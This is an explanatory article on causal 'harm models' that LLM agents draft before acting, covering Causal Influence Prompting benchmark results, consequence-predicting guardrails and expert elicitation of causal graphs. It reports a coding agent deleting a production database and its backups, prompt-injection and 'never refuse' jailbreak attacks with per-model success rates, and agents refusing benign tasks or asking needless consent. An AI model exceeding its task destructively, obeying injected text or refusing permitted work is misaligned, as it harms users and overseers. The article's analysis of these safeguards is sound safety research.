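# How reliable are causal models that language models write to keep their own actions safe

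## Causal graphs, interventions and harm models

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages. Researchers have begun to ask some agents for a causal model before they act. This model, called a harm model, is a diagram of what each possible action could lead to, including damage, and the agent consults it when choosing what to do. A harm model is self-authored if the language model that chooses the action, or a close relative of that model, wrote it. The usefulness of a self-authored harm model for safety depends on whether its arrows, which show what causes what, are correct.

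### Nodes and arrows

A causal graph consists of variables, drawn as nodes, and arrows between them. A variable is anything that can take one value or another, such as whether a backup exists or how much disk space is free. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* defines this through intervention: hold every other variable constant, change X by force, and ask whether Y can change. Making rain would affect whether there is mud, and making mud would not affect the rain, so the arrow runs from rain to mud. X is an indirect cause of Y when the arrows lead from one to the other through variables in between. The graphs here contain no cycles, meaning that nobody who follows the arrows forward ever returns to the starting point. (Apparent loops, such as poverty causing sickness and sickness causing poverty, come apart once each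 variable has a date.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. In a graph with only two nodes, a switch and a lamp, the switch directly causes the lamp to light. If the graph also has a node for the current in the wire, the switch becomes an indirect cause, though nothing about the lamp has changed. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore draw different arrows.

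Leaving out an arrow between two nodes is also a claim. By the usual convention, it means that neither node directly affects the other. The graph doesn't show how strong an effect is or what form it takes, and it depends on conditions that it leaves out. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, with nodes for the gas knob, the igniter, the flame and the meat. It has no node for oxygen, because a cook can safely assume there is enough. An agent that leaves out whether the backups work is assuming that they do, which is much riskier.

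### Seeing and setting

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. It can make them correlate even if neither affects the other, and it can make a real effect seem reversed. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, illustrates this with a 1986 comparison of kidney-stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78.0% of 350 cases, and a newer, less aggressive procedure in 82.6% of another 350. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Doctors tended to use the newer procedure for small stones, which are easier to clear, so stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. If each treatment had been used on the same mix of stones as in all 700 patients, open surgery would have succeeded in about 83% of cases and the newer procedure in about 78%.

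A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Exercise lowers cholesterol, and lower cholesterol reduces the risk of a heart attack, so cholesterol mediates part of the effect of exercise on that risk. An analyst who mistakes cholesterol for a confounder and holds it fixed will miss that part of the benefit, as Glymour warns, and will underestimate how much exercise helps.

Both mistakes come from overlooking the difference between observing a variable and setting it. The notation do(x) means setting a variable to the value x by acting on it. To find the effects using a graph, one erases the arrows that point into that variable, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves the other arrows in place.

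The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where the difference between observing an action and choosing it changes a decision. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, and cannot tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines. An observer should put the chance of a migraine at about 0.65 if Cheryl eats a banana and about 0.12 if she doesn't, because eating one is evidence of the deficiency. If Cheryl decides for herself whether to eat one, her decision removes the arrow from deficiency to banana, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 either way. Suppose a banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20. With the observational probabilities, the expected value is about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so she would abstain. With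 the interventional probabilities, the values are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat the banana.

Philosophers still disagree about what this example shows. If Cheryl knows that she is intervening, she may no longer believe that the deficiency is causing her choice, and then the two calculations give the same result. Whichever side is right, an agent about to run a command needs to know what will happen if it does, and records of what usually accompanied such commands can make running it look better or worse than it is.

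Correlations also don't always show which way an arrow points. A and C are correlated but become independent once B is taken into account if A causes B and B causes C, if the chain runs the other way, or if B causes both A and C. Telling these graphs apart requires an intervention, or knowledge or assumptions from outside the data. A language model that writes a harm model before acting relies mostly on background knowledge.

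### Diagrams with decisions in them

A causal influence diagram marks which variables the agent controls and which ones anyone cares about, which a plain causal graph does not. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a causal graph without cycles that has three classes of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes stand for the outcomes it is trying to optimise, and no arrow may leave them. Chance nodes stand for all other facts and events (the 2021 paper calls them structure nodes, but *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses the more common name). An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. The agent's task is to pick, for each thing it might observe, the decision that maximises the expected sum of the utilities.

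Decision analysts invented influence diagrams to help people make decisions. Everitt and colleagues used them to analyze, from the outside, what a trained system would have an incentive to do. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have the agent itself draft a diagram of its task and read it before acting. They require the agent to label every utility node as either "helpful" or "safety", so that completing the task and avoiding damage appear as separate outcomes.

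### Why ask an agent to write one

Harm often occurs a step or two after the action that caused it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* that this is why safeguards that react only to the current step fall short, since an action can look safe now but change the environment in a way that causes damage later.

According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent working for PocketOS, a car-rental software company, misread a routine task in April 2026, deleted the production database and every backup, and caused a 30-hour outage. The backups were lost because they were on the same storage volume as the data. Crane, speaking for PocketOS in Information Age, said that the hosting company's documentation mentioned this, but that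 he had not known it. Rental firms found three months of reservations gone. The loss seems to have been temporary, and Wicho (2026) describes it that way in *Cruce de cables*, an account of what appears to be the same incident. A harm model that traced the damage from the deletion to the backups, then to the bookings and the rental firms' customers, would have given a reason against the deletion, but only if its author had known or looked up where the backups were.

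Agents do not reliably check facts before they act. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that all 19 open-weight models it tested typically acted at the first opportunity, even when they could have gathered information about which action was correct. Having to name the variables that harm depends on might slow an agent down before it acts, since including a node such as "backup exists" could prompt it to check whether there is a backup.

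Designers also want a written model because somebody else can read it. Hahm and colleagues argue that formalizing the decision process permits external verification. A human or automatic reviewer can check the model's list of arrows and object to any of them before any command runs.

None of this makes the predictions reliable. *SafePred* (2026), which describes a guardrail that forecasts the consequences of an agent's actions, argues that forecasting makes a guardrail better at recognising long-term risks than one that only reacts. Zhao and colleagues then tested such forecasts by giving seven language models recorded agent runs and asking whether the current action, or one up to five actions later, would be risky. Most actions were harmless, so a forecast of "safe" was usually right, and a model could have respectable accuracy while missing many of the risky cases. Performance also dropped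 substantially when the models forecast further ahead. The models gave verdicts with a short rationale and no causal graph, so the results apply only loosely to harm models. Still, the tested models were worst at predicting delayed harm, and predicting it is the main reason for wanting a harm model.

### A disk to clean

One small case will serve from here on. An agent has a job to finish, and the disk is too full. It may delete old log files, compress them, or decline to touch them. The logs contain an audit record, a history of who did what on the system, which the company may need later. The true graph has six nodes and five arrows:

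- **clean-up action → free space**: deleting or compressing the logs releases room on the disk.
- **free space → task done**: the job can finish once there is enough room.
- **clean-up action → audit record lost**: deletion destroys the logs' copy of the record, while compression keeps it.
- **backup exists → audit record lost**: with a second copy elsewhere, the record survives the deletion.
- **audit record lost → harm**: the company suffers if it needs the record and no longer has it.

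The clean-up action is the decision node. "Task done" and "harm" are the utility nodes, the first for helpfulness and the second for safety, and the other three are chance nodes. Deletion leads to harm only through the loss of the record, so that loss is a mediator. An agent that reasoned "assuming the record is safe, deletion does no harm" would have held the mediator fixed and so ignored the only way deletion causes harm.

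The backup node reflects a real risk. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that a Swedish programme's finished season had vanished from a production server and that the edit could not be recovered because the backup system had failed. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. In the disk-space graph, no arrow runs from "backup exists" to the clean-up action, so the agent chooses without knowing whether there is a backup. Checking first adds that arrow. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has value of information when observing it before the decision would raise the best expected utility the agent can reach. The graph allows the backup to have such value because whether a backup exists affects harm even after the agent has chosen its action. How much the check is worth depends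 on probabilities, which come later.

The same example shows how seeing differs from setting for an agent. Suppose the company's administrators have always looked for a backup before deleting logs. Their history will then show many deletions and hardly any lost records. The backup was a confounder in that history because it influenced both whether people deleted logs and whether the record survived. An agent that takes the history as proof that deletion is safe, and deletes without looking for a backup, makes the same mistake as someone who relies on the kidney-stone totals.

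### Wrong arrows and wrong decisions

To judge a draft, researchers compare it with a reference graph, which may come from experts, published work or a simulator. Here the reference is the true graph. A missing edge is an arrow in the reference graph that the draft lacks. Without the arrow from the clean-up action to the loss of the record, no path leads from deletion to harm, so deletion looks harmless. A spurious edge is an arrow in the draft that the reference graph lacks, such as one straight from the clean-up action to harm, which could make even compression look dangerous. A reversed edge joins the right two variables in the wrong direction. For example, an arrow from "audit record lost" to "backup exists" would imply that making a backup does nothing to protect the record. That draft is false even though it contains no cycle and follows the rules for drawing diagrams.

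An agent makes an unsafe error when it takes an action that a correct harm model would have ruled out, and an overcautious error when it refuses or defers an action that a correct harm model would have allowed. Both errors are judged against the correct model, not the outcome. If that model rules out deleting the logs without a check, an agent that does so has made an unsafe error even if a backup later turns up. If the model allows compressing them, an agent that declines to do so or stops to ask permission has made an overcautious error.

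Tests of agents often measure safety and helpfulness separately. ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, scores each run on both, and *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes a fundamental trade-off between conservative behaviour and more aggressive task completion. An agent that only becomes more timid makes fewer unsafe errors but more overcautious ones. More accurate arrows in the causal graph could reduce both kinds of error, since an agent that knows how the record gets lost has a reason to avoid blind deletion but not to refuse compression.

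## How an agent drafts a causal model and acts on it

Causal Influence Prompting, a method from Hahm and colleagues, is the best-documented way to get an agent to produce a harm model. A language model writes a causal influence diagram of the task, which the agent reads before acting, and the language model can revise the diagram after every result. In the main experiments, the same model also chooses the actions, so the agent writes its own harm model.

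### Drafting the diagram

The language model starts with two inputs: the user's instruction and a list of the actions open to the agent. In the disk-cleaning example, these would be the request to finish the job and commands such as "delete" and "compress". The model gets no file listing, documentation or record of earlier runs, so anything in the first draft about an audit record or a backup comes from its general knowledge. The model is prompted to identify the risks (with a note that there may be none), describe the nodes, explain how they connect, and begin with a chance node called "User Instruction".

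The language model builds the diagram by calling functions. One function adds a node and takes a name, a description and an identifier, such as C1 for a chance node, D1 for a decision node or U1 for a utility node. Another adds an arrow and takes the identifiers of the two nodes and a sentence on how the first affects the second. No function takes a probability or a utility value, so an agent can't use the diagram to do the kind of calculation that settled whether Cheryl should eat the banana. It has to read the sentences and weigh them in words.

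A third function uses standard graph algorithms to check the diagram for cycles, disconnected parts and other structural faults. The model can call it at any point, and it also runs automatically when the model submits its draft. If it finds a fault, it returns an error message identifying the fault, and the model can try again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

If a draft of the disk-space graph lacks the arrow from the clean-up action to the loss of the audit record, the graph splits into two pieces, one about free space and one about the record, and this check reports the break. Adding any arrow that joins the pieces clears the error, even if that arrow is wrong. A draft that leaves out the audit record entirely also passes, because the remaining chain from clean-up to free space to finished job is connected and has no cycles. The check would also pass a draft that reverses the arrow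 between the backup and the lost record, or one that adds a spurious arrow straight from the clean-up action to harm. It can't catch a false or absent cause because it has no facts about the world to compare the diagram with.

One example printed by Hahm and colleagues shows how many flaws can remain in an agent's diagram. A coding agent has received Python code that would create a user account without permission. Its diagram has five nodes, for the user's instruction, "Execute Code", "Reject Task", the utility of successful execution and the utility of unauthorized user creation. As printed, an arrow runs from the instruction to "Reject Task", but none runs to "Execute Code". By the usual convention for arrows into decision nodes, this means the agent knows the instruction when deciding whether to reject the task but not when deciding whether to run the code. The diagram also shows executing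 and rejecting as two separate decisions, although choosing one rules out the other. Still, it correctly links the danger of unauthorized user creation to executing the code, which may be all the agent needed from it.

### Acting on the diagram and revising it

Once a draft diagram has passed, the system lists every node and arrow, with its description, in the agent's prompt. Before each action, the agent must state which node matches the current stage of the task, what would be most helpful given the causes and effects, and which harmful consequences the diagram contains. It then decides whether following the instruction is safe and picks an action, though nothing forces that choice to agree with the diagram.

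In one phone task, the user asks the agent to forward the most recent message to John, and the message contains a verification code. The diagram runs from the instruction to the choice of message, then to the choice of how to forward it, and ends in two outcomes, successful forwarding and "Privacy Violation". An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the diagram explained the risk and asked for the user's consent. When the same model had an ordinary safety prompt instead, it wrote that sensitive information should not be shared, and then shared the message. The harm depends on what the message contains, but the diagram has no node for that, so the agent had to notice the code on the screen by itself. The diagram seems to have worked more as a reminder that privacy was at stake than as a model of how the violation would happen.

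After each action, the language model receives the old diagram, the latest action and the latest observation. It can then add nodes and arrows, rewrite the descriptions of existing ones, or leave the diagram unchanged. The prompt includes an instruction to leave it unchanged if the observation contains no explicit sign of risk.

Hahm and colleagues list no function that deletes a node or an arrow, so an agent that discovers a spurious arrow can rewrite the sentence attached to it but can't remove it. A reversed arrow is worse because the agent can't add the correct one either. If the draft has an arrow from "audit record lost" to "backup exists", adding the correct arrow creates a two-node cycle, which the check will reject. Under the rule for skipping refinement, an agent that learns of an unprotected audit record also has a reason to revise its diagram, while one that learns of a sound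 backup is in effect told to leave the diagram unchanged. The procedure is therefore probably better at adding missing dangers than at correcting imaginary ones.

### Results on three benchmarks

Hahm and colleagues tested the method on phone control, code execution and openly harmful requests, with four language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. Much stronger models have appeared since and might draft better diagrams or need them less.

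RedCode-Exec, the largest of the three benchmarks, has 4,050 test cases in 25 scenarios, such as deleting sensitive files. The agent either receives risky code to run or has to write it, and the code actually runs in an isolated container. The refusal rate is the share of cases the agent declines, and the attack success rate is the share in which the harmful code has its intended effect. The comparison includes a basic prompt that asks the agent to think before each action, and a safety-aware prompt that also tells it to evaluate risks and avoid or modify dangerous commands.

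| Model | Basic prompt: refused / attack succeeded | Safety-aware prompt: refused / attack succeeded | With diagram: refused / attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% / 69.9% | 30.8% / 54.2% | 46.9% / 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% / 73.1% | 26.0% / 45.7% | 48.2% / 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% / 64.4% | 42.3% / 42.9% | 50.7% / 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% / 73.4% | 22.3% / 59.9% | 34.8% / 52.1% |

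Every model did better with the diagram on both measures. The attack success rate is the fairer comparison, because the safety-aware prompt told agents to replace risky commands with safer ones where possible, and a replacement doesn't count as a refusal. Compared with that prompt, the diagram lowered the attack success rate by between about 5 percentage points for Claude and about 12 for GPT-4o and Gemini. Even with a diagram, between a third and a half of the attacks succeeded. The benchmark also has no harmless tasks, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

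In MobileSafetyBench, the agent operates an emulated Android phone. Hahm and colleagues used 35 high-risk tasks to measure refusals and 35 low-risk tasks to measure how often the agent reached its goal. They compared the diagram with safety-guided chain of thought, a prompt that lists concerns such as privacy and financial loss and makes the agent write down the dangers before it acts. With the diagram, GPT-4o refused 80% of the high-risk tasks, 54 percentage points more than with that prompt. Claude with a diagram refused 86%.

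Most of this gain depended on revising the diagram. GPT-4o refused 13 of the 35 high-risk tasks (37.1%) when it kept its first draft throughout, and 28 when it could refine the draft. Refinement made almost no difference on RedCode-Exec (46.4% without it and 46.9% with it) and added less than two points on AgentHarm, the third benchmark. Hahm and colleagues explain that the instruction in RedCode-Exec already contains the harmful code, while danger in the phone tasks often appears along the way. In one phone task, the user tells the agent to follow Brian's suggestion in a text message. The agent discovers only during the task that the conversation is about planning a theft, so its first draft could not have included that danger.

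This explanation is plausible, but the ablation doesn't show that the causal structure produced the gain. The refinement prompt also includes an instruction to describe everything in the latest observation that indicates a potential risk. An agent that did this at every step and kept the results as a plain list, without arrows, might have improved just as much, but Hahm and colleagues did not test one.

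AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks, including fraud and illegal drug sales, and 176 benign counterparts, all with simulated tools. GPT-4o with a diagram refused 86.9% of the harmful tasks, about 13 points more than with the safety prompt. The overall improvement was modest because ordinary safety prompts already made models refuse many of these blatant requests.

### Attacks through the agent's surroundings

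Ten more phone tasks test indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a message or post that the agent will read. The attacker writes that the user has consented to an action such as a bank transfer or stock sale. GPT-4o withstood one of the ten attacks with the ordinary safety prompt and seven with the diagram. Claude went from seven to ten and Gemini from none to one, while Qwen stayed at three.

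Hahm and colleagues credit the diagram with keeping the agent focused on the user's original request. In one case, it linked "Check the Latest Post" directly to successful completion, so the agent checked the post, found its task complete and stopped. But because the agent refines the diagram with new observations, an attacker's text can also influence it. Gemini and Qwen, the two models that gained least, sometimes responded to an injected instruction by adding incorrect nodes. The structural check does not protect against this, because a graph with a false node can still be well formed.

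A second attack tells the model never to refuse and forbids phrases such as "I cannot". Under this attack, the diagram raised Claude's refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 51.1% to 86.9%, and GPT-4o's from 51.1% to 74.4%. Gemini's rose only from 6.2% to 9.6%, and Qwen's from 0.6% to 1.1% (two of 176 tasks). The diagram evidently helps much only if the model already refuses many of these tasks without it.

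### The price in money and in harmless work

On the phone tasks, each GPT-4o action cost 2.7 cents with the diagram and just under 1 cent with the safety prompt. The diagram also roughly tripled the cost per action on the other two benchmarks. Writing the first diagram added 3 to 4 cents per task.

The method also made agents more hesitant. On the low-risk phone tasks, GPT-4o and Claude reached their goals up to 14 percentage points less often than with the other prompts, or about five of the 35 tasks. This was mainly because they asked for consent before reading text messages, even when the user had told them to look something up in one. The benchmark ends the task at that point. Hahm and colleagues describe the method as having no noticeable side effects on this benchmark, which seems generous. In everyday use, a person could answer yes and let the agent continue, so asking for consent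 would be less of a hindrance than it was in the benchmark.

On AgentHarm, agents refused some of the benign tasks, such as buying distilled water on the dark web or sharing encrypted files. The benchmark counts these refusals as failures, but Hahm and colleagues defend them as putting privacy and safety first. Distilled water is harmless, but dealing with an anonymous seller on the dark web might not be. Whether refusing the purchase was overcautious depends on whether a correct causal model of the possible harms would show the purchase to be safe, and nobody drew one.

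Refining the causal diagram did not make GPT-4o more cautious on the phone tasks. It completed 21 of the 35 low-risk tasks with refinement and 17 without it. This is weak evidence against the worry that revising a diagram only adds dangers to it, because the difference is just four tasks.

### What a cheaper author shows

To save money, Hahm and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, write and refine the diagrams while GPT-4o still chose the actions. On RedCode-Exec, this cut the cost per action by about half, while the refusal rate stayed at 47% and attack success was 41% instead of 42%. On the phone tasks, refusals stayed at 80%, and the agent completed one fewer low-risk task. Safety got worse only on AgentHarm, where refusals fell from 87% to 80%, or by about 12 tasks.

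This is the closest the study comes to testing whether a better harm model makes a safer agent, and the result has several possible explanations. The smaller model may have drafted diagrams that were just as good. The danger of running code that deletes sensitive files is obvious, and a modest model may know all the causal facts that these tasks require. Or its diagrams may have been worse, and GPT-4o may have made up for it because it could read the code or the phone screen itself. If so, the diagram matters least when the danger is easy to see, and the disk-cleaning example would be a much harder test, because the command to delete old logs doesn't reveal that an audit record is among them.

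The content of the diagram may hardly matter. The agent sees a page of text about safety outcomes, and the prompt makes it explain the harmful consequences before it acts, which might be enough to make it more careful whatever the arrows are. RedCode-Exec would not distinguish this effect from a benefit of the diagram's content, because an agent that becomes suspicious of everything does well on it.

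Hahm and colleagues could have narrowed this down by scoring the two sets of diagrams against a reference graph, but they did not, so we have no count of missing, spurious or reversed edges in either set. They also did not test whether the benefit survived when agents were given a scrambled diagram or one from an unrelated task. Their results are evidence that the whole procedure changes behaviour, but we can't tell from them how accurate the harm models were or how much accuracy contributed.

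### Predicting consequences without a graph

Researchers have since run a control similar to the missing one on a related kind of safeguard. Several guardrails from 2026 predict an action's consequences, as a harm model does, but without drawing a graph.

*SafePred* takes the most similar approach. A language model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the agent's plan and a set of safety policies. It describes the short-term and long-term consequences in plain language and lists the policies that the action would violate. If the predicted risk is too high, the guardrail sends the action back with advice, and the agent revises its plan. The guardrail is meant to catch delayed risks, such as cleaning logs now and making a later audit impossible, which could also happen in the disk example. On OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, compliance with the policies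 rose from 87% without a guardrail to 99%, and task success rose from 22% to 35%. Most of the gain in task success was lost when the predictor was an open-weight model without extra training, because these models often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk.

In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a model that describes in words the next screen a tap on a phone would produce and labels the action safe or unsafe. Unlike Hahm and colleagues, they scored the predictions directly. The model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for people. These predictions are easy to check because the next screen soon appears, whereas an arrow in a harm model may concern an event that happens months later, or that never happens if the agent is careful.

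Yu and colleagues also give a reason to distrust refusal rates. They sorted the 150 high-risk tasks in an expanded MobileSafetyBench into 14 where the instruction itself was dangerous and 136 where the danger arose only during execution. An untrained guard model, given only the instructions, flagged 12 of the 14, but it also flagged 18 that were harmless as worded, a precision of 40%. A benchmark that scores high-risk tasks by whether the agent refused would count all 18 as successes. A high refusal rate can therefore include refusals for the wrong reasons, and this may be true of the rates that Hahm and colleagues report on their smaller version of the benchmark.

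Some guardrails give up readable predictions altogether. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, compress the history of a run into a set of numbers, predict how the proposed action would change them, and compute two risk scores, one for immediate harm and one for danger that is building up. Each call takes about 25 milliseconds. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, the system flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs it had not seen before and 3.7% of the safe ones. On AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, it flagged 29.4% of the safe runs. A reviewer who disagrees with a score has no arrow or sentence to object to. (*JANUS* (2026) keeps the prediction in words and trains a single model both to write it and to judge safety from it.)

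Lin and colleagues also retested *SafePred*, which flagged only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs, depending on the benchmark. These results aren't directly comparable to the 99% from the original experiments, in which the guardrail steered an agent as it worked. The retest measured whether it could recognize danger in runs and benchmarks that were new to it. The gap suggests that some of the original benefit came from the guardrail's advice and replanning rather than from detecting danger.

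Zhao and colleagues tested that suspicion. They built a gate that predicted the consequences of each action and returned risky ones to the agent for revision. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B on a set of digital office tasks, the gate raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Inverting the predictions cut task completion to 13.7 and raised safety to 90.1, presumably because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

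A safeguard can improve a safety score even when its predictions are worthless, which makes it more plausible that the diagrams' content mattered little when a cheaper model wrote them. This evidence applies only partly to diagrams, because the gate could block an action, whereas a diagram only advises. When Zhao and colleagues let agents choose whether to consult the predictions, the safety score changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points across four models. Those agents asked for a prediction in fewer than half of the runs, however, while an agent using Causal Influence Prompting sees its diagram at every step. In the phone tests, refining the diagram increased both refusals of risky tasks and completion of safe ones, whereas irrelevant predictions improved safety but reduced the work completed. This is some reason to think that the diagrams' content mattered on the phone, where new facts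 kept arriving, even if it mattered little on RedCode-Exec.

### Later work with causal graphs

Few researchers seem to have followed Hahm and colleagues in asking an acting agent to draft its own diagram of possible harm. In similar work, the model usually either drafts a diagram or acts, but not both. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (2025) prompts a language model to list causal nodes and arrows and then reason from them, but only to answer a yes-or-no question. *CIVeX* (2026) checks each tool call an agent proposes against an existing causal graph.

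*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies causal modelling after a run has finished. It treats the run as a causal model, goes back to a chosen step and intervenes there, for example by forcing a different action or replacing a tool's output. It then runs the agent forward several times from that point to show how much the outcome depended on the step. This can help explain a deletion that has already happened, and it measures causes by intervention, whereas a drafted diagram relies on the language model's assumptions. *CauProphet* (2026) cites two 2025 systems that use causal models in an agent's planning, Causal-Aware Large Language Models and CausalPlan. Their stated aims are better decisions and more efficient collaboration between agents, not avoiding harm.

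## How experts' causal models are elicited, biased and disputed

Scoring an agent's diagram requires a reference graph, which domain experts usually draw using a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Their graphs also have faults, and two groups of experts rarely produce the same one. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers draw causal graphs to decide which variables a statistical analysis should hold fixed. Some comes from engineering and hospital safety, where teams list the ways a process could fail, which is closer to the purpose of a harm model.

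### Drawing the arrows

Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, set out a four-phase procedure and tried it on the question of what changes when patients in English primary care consult a doctor or nurse by writing through an online system. They invited 20 people who knew the service, including patients, clinicians, researchers and health service managers, to a two-and-a-half-hour workshop.

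In the first phase, brainstorming, the facilitator asks someone to explain the intervention so that everyone means the same thing by it. The participants then list the outcomes they expect and the factors that determine who gets the intervention. They begin to draw arrows, writing down a reason for each if possible.

The second phase, refinement, narrows the graph to one outcome. One group in the workshop chose the use of hospital services. The facilitator is supposed to start from a saturated graph, in which each variable has an arrow to every later one, and ask which arrows the group can remove and how confident it is about each. The group also looks for common causes it has missed.

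Meanwhile, the organisers have drawn a graph from published studies. In the exposition phase, they show it to the experts and ask what to add or remove. In the last phase, reconciliation, they merge all the graphs, keep every confounder that either side named, and circulate the result for comment.

Workshop participants new to causal graphs found it hard to draw arrows themselves, so the facilitators drew while they talked. The groups spent the refinement phase naming confounders, and the researchers had to settle the remaining arrows afterwards. Time ran out before exposition, so the researchers emailed their graphs instead and got few replies. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the same team drew the graphs from the literature, wrote up the workshop and merged the two. An "expert" graph can therefore contain a good deal of the organisers' judgement.

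Removing arrows from a full graph also gives a different result from adding them to an empty one, even if the people involved hold the same beliefs. *Building causal models in pain research* (De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues, 2025) followed the same four phases, and its researchers kept any arrow they were unsure about. An arrow in such a graph may therefore mean only that nobody was willing to rule it out. An agent using Causal Influence Prompting instead starts with one node and adds the arrows it generates. If its draft were scored against a graph made by removal, many arrows would appear to be missing, including some that the experts doubted.

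### Putting numbers on the graph

A graph drawn this way has no probabilities in it. An agent would need some to calculate the value of looking for a backup before deleting logs, and the number required grows quickly as causes are added. In the disk-cleaning example, the loss of the audit record depends on the action (delete, compress or leave alone) and on whether a backup exists, so that node needs 3 × 2 = 6 probabilities. One more cause with two possible values would double that to 12. Analysts ask experts for these probabilities when there are no records to estimate them from.

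The wording of a question can change the answer about a hundredfold. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which groups judged how often various conditions kill. One group estimated the number of deaths per 100,000 heart attack patients, and its average answer was about 13,000. Another group estimated how many patients survive for each one who dies, and its answers converted to 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250.

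Several protocols are designed to make such judgements more dependable. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, each expert privately writes down a range and a middle value for the unknown quantity, and a facilitator fits a probability curve to them. The experts then discuss why their curves differ and agree on one that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This lets them accept the result without giving up their own opinions.

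Roger Cooke's method instead weights experts by their performance on a test. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers test questions from the same field, for which the analyst already knows the answers. For each quantity, the expert gives three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the lowest figure, nine between the lowest and middle figures, nine between the middle and highest, and one above the highest. The further the actual pattern is from this, the lower the expert's calibration score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value by giving a very wide range. The expert's weight is based on the product of the two scores, and an expert with very poor calibration gets a weight of zero.

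Suppose one expert estimates a 0.1 chance that a deletion permanently loses the audit record, and another estimates 0.6. The plain average is 0.35. If the experts are weighted by their results on test questions, with 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the pooled estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. This method works only if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real one, and good test questions are hard to find for harms that have rarely happened.

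The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the discussion but doesn't require agreement. Each expert looks into the question and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, and then a best estimate. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts discuss them and answer again in private, and the facilitator combines the second answers, often by taking a simple average.

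All of these protocols start from a question that somebody has already framed. An expert might mention during the discussion that the backups sit on the same storage volume as the data, but no formula for pooling the experts' estimates can add a cause that is missing from the graph.

### Too sure, and swayed by the wrong things

When experts give a range to express their uncertainty, it is usually too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set bounds meant to contain the truth 98% of the time, the truth falls outside them in 20% to 50% of cases. They also describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave bounds meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven missed. If the engineers were well calibrated and their errors were independent, that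 would happen only once in 128 tries. But engineers with similar training are likely to make similar errors, so the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

In another experiment, 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 should have been right 99% of the time, but only 73% were. Slovic and colleagues favour the explanation that people don't notice how flimsy the assumptions behind their knowledge are. Thirty per cent of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 to the false claim that homicide was more common than suicide. They may have found homicides easier to recall, without considering that ease of recall is a poor guide to frequency.

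Training reduced overconfidence a little. In a second experiment, a new group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration. The share of answers given at odds of 50 to 1 or higher fell from more than half to about a third. Accuracy on those answers rose from roughly 78% to 83%, but answers at such odds should be right at least 98% of the time.

Narrow ranges may come partly from anchoring, the habit of starting from some number and adjusting too little. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy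 did not reduce the effect. An expert who starts with a best guess and widens it into a range may be anchoring on that guess, which is why experts using the IDEA protocol give the extremes first.

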